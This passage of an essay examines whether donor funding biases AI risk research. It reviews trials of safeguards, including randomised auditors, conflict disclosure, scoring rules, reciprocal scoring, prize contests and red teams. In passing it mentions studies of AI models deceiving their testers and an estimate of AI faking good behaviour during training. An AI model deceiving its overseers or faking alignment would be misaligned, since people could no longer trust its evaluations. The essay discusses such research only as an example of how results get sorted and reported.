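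METR is best known for measuring how quickly AI abilities grow, so evidence that impressive test scores didn't translate into useful work was awkward for its cause. It was also awkward for Anthropic, because the programmers mainly used its Claude models. If Bass's theory is right, METR had two reasons to leave the study unpublished. But surprising findings like this one attract attention whichever side they help. An unsurprising, reassuring result, such as a model failing a dangerous task as everyone expected, would be a harder test of METR's willingness to publish.

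METR then ran a larger experiment with newer tools and reported different results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, though the margin of error for each figure included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and the tasks left were often ones where AI helped least. METR therefore decided to change the design instead of presenting either figure as a firm estimate.

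METR had good reasons to discount the weak result in 2026, and its 2025 study, whose awkward result it accepted, has a smaller version of the same problem. A suspicious reader could still ask whether METR would have looked as hard for flaws if the second experiment had shown a large gain straight away. Nobody can tell from the published papers, because they don't show what METR would have checked if the results had been different.

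### What a fair count would need

A fair count of how often funded research leans toward alarm would start from a full list of the studies that donors paid for, including unpublished ones. Critics can cite funded papers that exaggerated a danger and defenders can cite funded papers that found none, but both choose their examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show the overall rate.

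Coefficient's public database, which lists 226 AI safety grants for 2025, would be a good start. But it leaves out some grants, and a three-year grant to run an organisation may pay for dozens of studies. So each grantee would also have to register every experiment before running it, including the question, the main measurement and the planned analysis, as researchers do for drug trials. Someone could then compare the register with what was published.

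If groups publish 90% of their alarming results but only 60% of their reassuring ones, about 29 registered studies of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Redwood, METR and a few other large grantees could probably supply that many within a couple of years.

Sorting the results would be harder. A paper showing that an AI model deceives its testers is alarming, while a paper showing that a new method catches the deception is reassuring but also benefits the group that invented it. The register would have to state in advance which outcome would raise a reasonable person's estimate of the danger and which would lower it. People who don't know the funder should then judge whether the conclusion in the abstract matches the data.

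The count would also need the same kind of register from AI companies and from laboratories with no stake in AI risk, because a gap between two groups that both have a stake can't show how much bias each contributed.

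## Trials of safeguards against the bias

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. The experiment is probably the best evidence that removing a financial incentive can make experts' reports more accurate.

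Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the results. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees, usually less than the cost of proper measurements, so some auditors were probably making up their figures. Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the new system's readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

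To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges remeasure some of its factories. The auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely put a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

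Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings at factories under the old system inflate the average effect, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that required random assignment.

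Nobody can say for certain which part of the package worked, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but the comparison between years wasn't randomised.

A funder of risk research could draw reviewers by lot, pay them a fixed fee whatever they conclude, and have another laboratory repeat a random fifth of the experiments it funds. If a group published ten exaggerated results, the laboratory would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of them. Paying for accuracy would work for results that someone can measure again, such as how often an AI model deceives its testers, but not for the probability of extinction.

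Gujarat's central pool would be hard to copy in AI safety. The people who ran it wanted true readings. In AI safety, one donor supplies most of the money, and a pool filled by that donor would still favour the donor's views. The problem with the auditors was also mostly fabrication, which is easier to stop than gradual bias in sincere beliefs.

### Declaring the conflict

Most institutions have the expert disclose the conflict of interest, which is a much cheaper safeguard. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, students guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for more accurate guesses. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, gave them advice. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table uses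 the full results from Cain's dissertation.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated their private estimates by about $3, and those who had to disclose the conflict exaggerated theirs by about $7. Listeners who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than listeners whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was nearly $8 higher.

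The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration happened to cancel out everyone's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth. A second experiment used house prices, which people estimated better. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed it $255,000. Listeners again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

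Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel that misleading a listener is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

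Disclosure can even make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people whose adviser recommended the worse draw, 52% took it when the conflict was hidden and 81% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. A donor who knows a grantee personally might feel the same.

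The harm doesn't appear in every experiment. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that advisers deceived people equally often with and without disclosure, and that disclosure didn't make deception seem more acceptable to them.

Other researchers have found that disclosure works if listeners get feedback, can punish bad advisers, or deal with advisers whose profession puts clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, because the advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the true answer and gave advice outside it. Real experts can usually say, often truthfully, that they believed their advice. Their reply is especially strong for estimates of extinction risk, which nobody can check.

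The advisers' private estimates in the coin experiment hardly differed, so most of their exaggeration was also deliberate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what advisers say than about what they come to believe.

Disclosure works better if the listener can also hear from someone without a conflict of interest. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) found that hearing from such an adviser improved people's decisions, but that people were poor judges of when they needed to. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the second opinion helped only under nearly perfect conditions, in which both opinions arrived together, both advisers' interests were disclosed, and the biased advice was obviously biased. For AI risk, it isn't clear who could serve as the adviser without a conflict.

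Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But that depends on clients finding out which advisers were right, and donors who pay for work on extinction risk never find out.

Disclosure also helps when experts can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, showed advisers a grid of dots and paid them more if the people they advised overestimated the number. On average, their advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 when it was disclosed. The next experiment let advisers decline the conflict and earn money for accuracy instead. When the conflict would stay hidden, 63% accepted it, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Average advice was then 62 dots too high without disclosure and only 8 with it.

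People who work on AI risk can avoid some conflicts in this way. METR, for example, turns down money from AI companies, and requiring evaluators to disclose such ties would give others a reason to turn it down too. But a researcher whose whole career is in the field necessarily earns a living from it.

Experts don't seem to make much use of disclosures either. *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a journal of emergency medicine. Showing a random group of reviewers the conflicts that authors had declared had no effect on how they rated the papers. The reviewers said conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that they lacked clear guidance on how a conflict should change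 their evaluation. A reader who learns that a safety donor paid for a study has the same difficulty, because nobody has measured how much to discount the study.

The best argument for disclosure may be that researchers can't compare studies by funder without it. More than a third of the trials in the largest medical comparison did not name their funders.

### Working through the alternatives

One remedy for one-sided thinking is to make experts consider other explanations in a fixed order. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested one such method, which Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. Each participant also received a letter, assigned at random, saying they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer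 or the court.

About half the participants then listed the evidence in a table and marked each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or neutral towards each of three hypotheses: that the abuse happened, that the child was lying, and that someone had influenced the child's account. They dropped any item that fitted all three equally well, and were told to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The others evaluated the case as experts usually do in Germany, where they must already consider alternative explanations.

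The side that hired the participants had no significant effect on how credible they found the allegation, but it did affect which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all of it favours the defence) to +1 (all of it favours the alleged victim), those hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower than those hired by the victim's lawyer. The table did not narrow this gap, which was 0.23 among participants who used the table and 0.14 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

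The trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers wanted at least 206 participants but couldn't find enough people who knew the subject, and more than half of those they found were still students. But in earlier trials of similar methods, telling people to look for evidence on both sides didn't help, and giving them alternative scenarios had at most a very small effect.

A likely reason is that the same person fills in every cell. Someone who leans toward the defence can list more evidence for it and mark doubtful items in its favour. Carlsmith's six premises have the same weakness, though critics can see which ones they disagree with.

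### Paying for accuracy

Paying forecasters by results should make exaggeration expensive. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment, and it is "proper" if forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. One common rule pays

$100 × (1 − (forecast − outcome)²),

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the payments to a forecaster who believes that the chance of a disaster next year is 5%.

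| Forecast | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $95.25 |
| 20% | $36.00 | $96.00 | $93.00 |

Under this rule, forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting honestly, but they lose little by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% expects to lose only $2.25 by reporting 20%. If the higher figure would bring in $10,000 more in grants, the stake would have to rise from $100 to about $444,000 to make honesty the better choice. The rule is weaker still for rare events, where reporting 1% when one believes 0.1% costs less than a cent.

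A proper scoring rule also rewards people only for reporting what they believe. A researcher whose belief has drifted from 5% to 20% will report 20% and expect to be paid well. Feedback over many questions could correct the belief, but larger prizes for accuracy mostly failed to reduce the bias in experiments that gave people a side or a stake.

The penalty for exaggerating is also weaker when the event is distant. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 paid in 2100 is worth about $2.70 today, so the $2.25 penalty shrinks to about 6 cents. Nobody could collect a payment after human extinction, so only the "if it doesn't" column matters for forecasts of extinction. The forecast that pays best in that column is 0%, and a forecaster who cared only about the money would give it whatever the evidence. This incentive lowers risk estimates instead of inflating them, but it makes the forecasts useless.

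In 2021, Ezra Karger and three colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to pay forecasters that can work within weeks even if the event is a century away. Two groups forecast the same event without talking to each other, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If members of both groups expect the others to be trying to forecast accurately, the best way to predict the other group's median is to do the same.

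In one test, using questions whose answers later became known, people paid by reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people paid under an ordinary scoring rule. In another, two groups of skilled forecasters gave similar estimates of how many Covid deaths different policies would prevent. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check these estimates, and both groups could be wrong. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.

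Reciprocal scoring is a poor safeguard if both groups come from the same field, because it would pay members to conform. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the 150 who joined the field had a median estimate of 22%. If an organiser divided those 150 into two groups, a member whose own estimate was 10% would earn the most by answering 22%, the other group's likely median.

### Paying for disagreement

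Funders can also pay for arguments against their own views. The FTX Future Fund's 2022 offer was by far the largest, but nobody won because FTX collapsed within two months and the fund's staff resigned. The offer therefore didn't test whether money on that scale can change a funder's mind.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest gave $225,000 to six essays, all of which argued either that there was less reason to worry about AI or that transformative AI was further away. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected AI either to make them rich or to kill them would save less, which would push up long-term interest rates. They concluded that rates were too low for financial markets to be expecting either outcome within 30 years. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would by default learn to fake good behaviour during training. Quintin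 Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour.

A funder that wanted only support for its grants would probably not have chosen these six. But a contest that rewards changing the judges' minds favours views they don't already hold, since an essay that repeats their view can't change their minds.

It is much less clear whether the funder changed its views. In its announcement, the funder said that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and it gave no updated probabilities. Its spending on AI safety kept growing, though new AI models may have justified the increase. Judges in future contests could settle the question with little effort by publishing their estimates before and after reading the entries.

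Prizes bring out arguments that might otherwise go unwritten, which directly counters selective reporting. They do less to close the career gap between sceptics and people who share the funder's worries, who can work on them for decades, because a sceptic who wins $50,000 still has to find another job. The $225,000 comes to about $1,700 for each of the 135 entries, and is about 0.13 per cent of the $168 million that the same funder gave to AI safety in 2024.

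### Red and blue teams

A funder could give sceptics steadier work by paying two teams, a blue team to build the case for a risk estimate and a red team to attack it. In the earlier example of published arguments, a reader's estimate rose from 1% to about 5% because sceptics had published four fewer arguments than believers. If a paid red team added another four, the reader's estimate would stay at 1%.

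Ord and colleagues explain why a second line of argument helps. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 5%. Two teams with the same training and reading list will probably share many such assumptions.

Teams would also develop their own biases. Debaters who were randomly assigned a side came to believe it a little more within 15 minutes, and a red team funded for a year might become more biased than that. This matters less if a third group listens to both teams and makes the estimate. Asking the teams themselves to agree would be a mistake, since the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely moved closer.

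Whoever picks the red team has a lot of power over the result. In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a red team to challenge the scientific consensus on climate change. Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency and had long fought climate regulation, took up the idea. Many climate scientists saw it as a way to give weak objections official standing, and the White House stopped the plan before it began. A company that sells AI might likewise sponsor a red team to give weak objections more standing.

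### Who does the checking

Most of these safeguards would not change who works in a field. A field whose members joined because they thought the risk was high might still have a median estimate of 22% after disclosing every grant, scoring every forecast and holding a contest every year.

| Safeguard | Selection of people | Motivated estimation | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers drawn by lot from the field, with rechecks | Remains | Probably falls for results that others can measure again | Falls if the rechecks cover unpublished work |
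| Disclosure | Remains, unless people avoid the conflict | Probably remains | Remains, but others can measure it |
| Structured comparison of hypotheses | Remains | No benefit found | No benefit found |
| Proper scoring rule | Remains | Discourages deliberate exaggeration more than sincere bias | Remains |
| Reciprocal scoring within the field | Remains, and dissent costs money | Little direct evidence | Remains |
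| Prizes for opposing arguments | Remains | Remains, unless the judges change their minds | Falls |
| Red and blue teams | Remains, unless outsiders make the estimate | Partly cancels if outsiders judge | Falls |

Choosing reviewers at random removes selection bias only if the list includes people outside the field. In the example, a reviewer drawn from the field's 150 members would typically put the risk at 22%, and one drawn from all 1,000 people would typically put it at 1%.

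A funder could pick 50 scientists at random from other fields and pay each to study the risk for three months. If their estimates of the odds varied by a factor of ten, as in the example, the margin of error on their median would be a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. At $50,000 each, the panel would cost $2.5 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving reported spending on AI safety in 2025. The scientists should write down their first estimates before they learn who is paying, because advisers who learned of a commission only after judging two assets gave less biased advice.

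The panel would also have weaknesses. Some scientists would refuse to take part, probably most often those who found the subject silly. The rest would know less than the specialists, and if people join the field because they understand the danger better, the panel's lower estimate would be the less accurate one.

The change in the panel's estimates over the three months would help separate these possibilities. If the scientists started at 1% and ended near 22%, selection would be a poor explanation for the field's high estimates, because people who had never chosen the field would have reached the same view. But most of what they read would have been written by people who already held that view. The funder could test the effect of the reading by giving a random half of the panel the usual list and the other half a list with equal space for a red team's replies.
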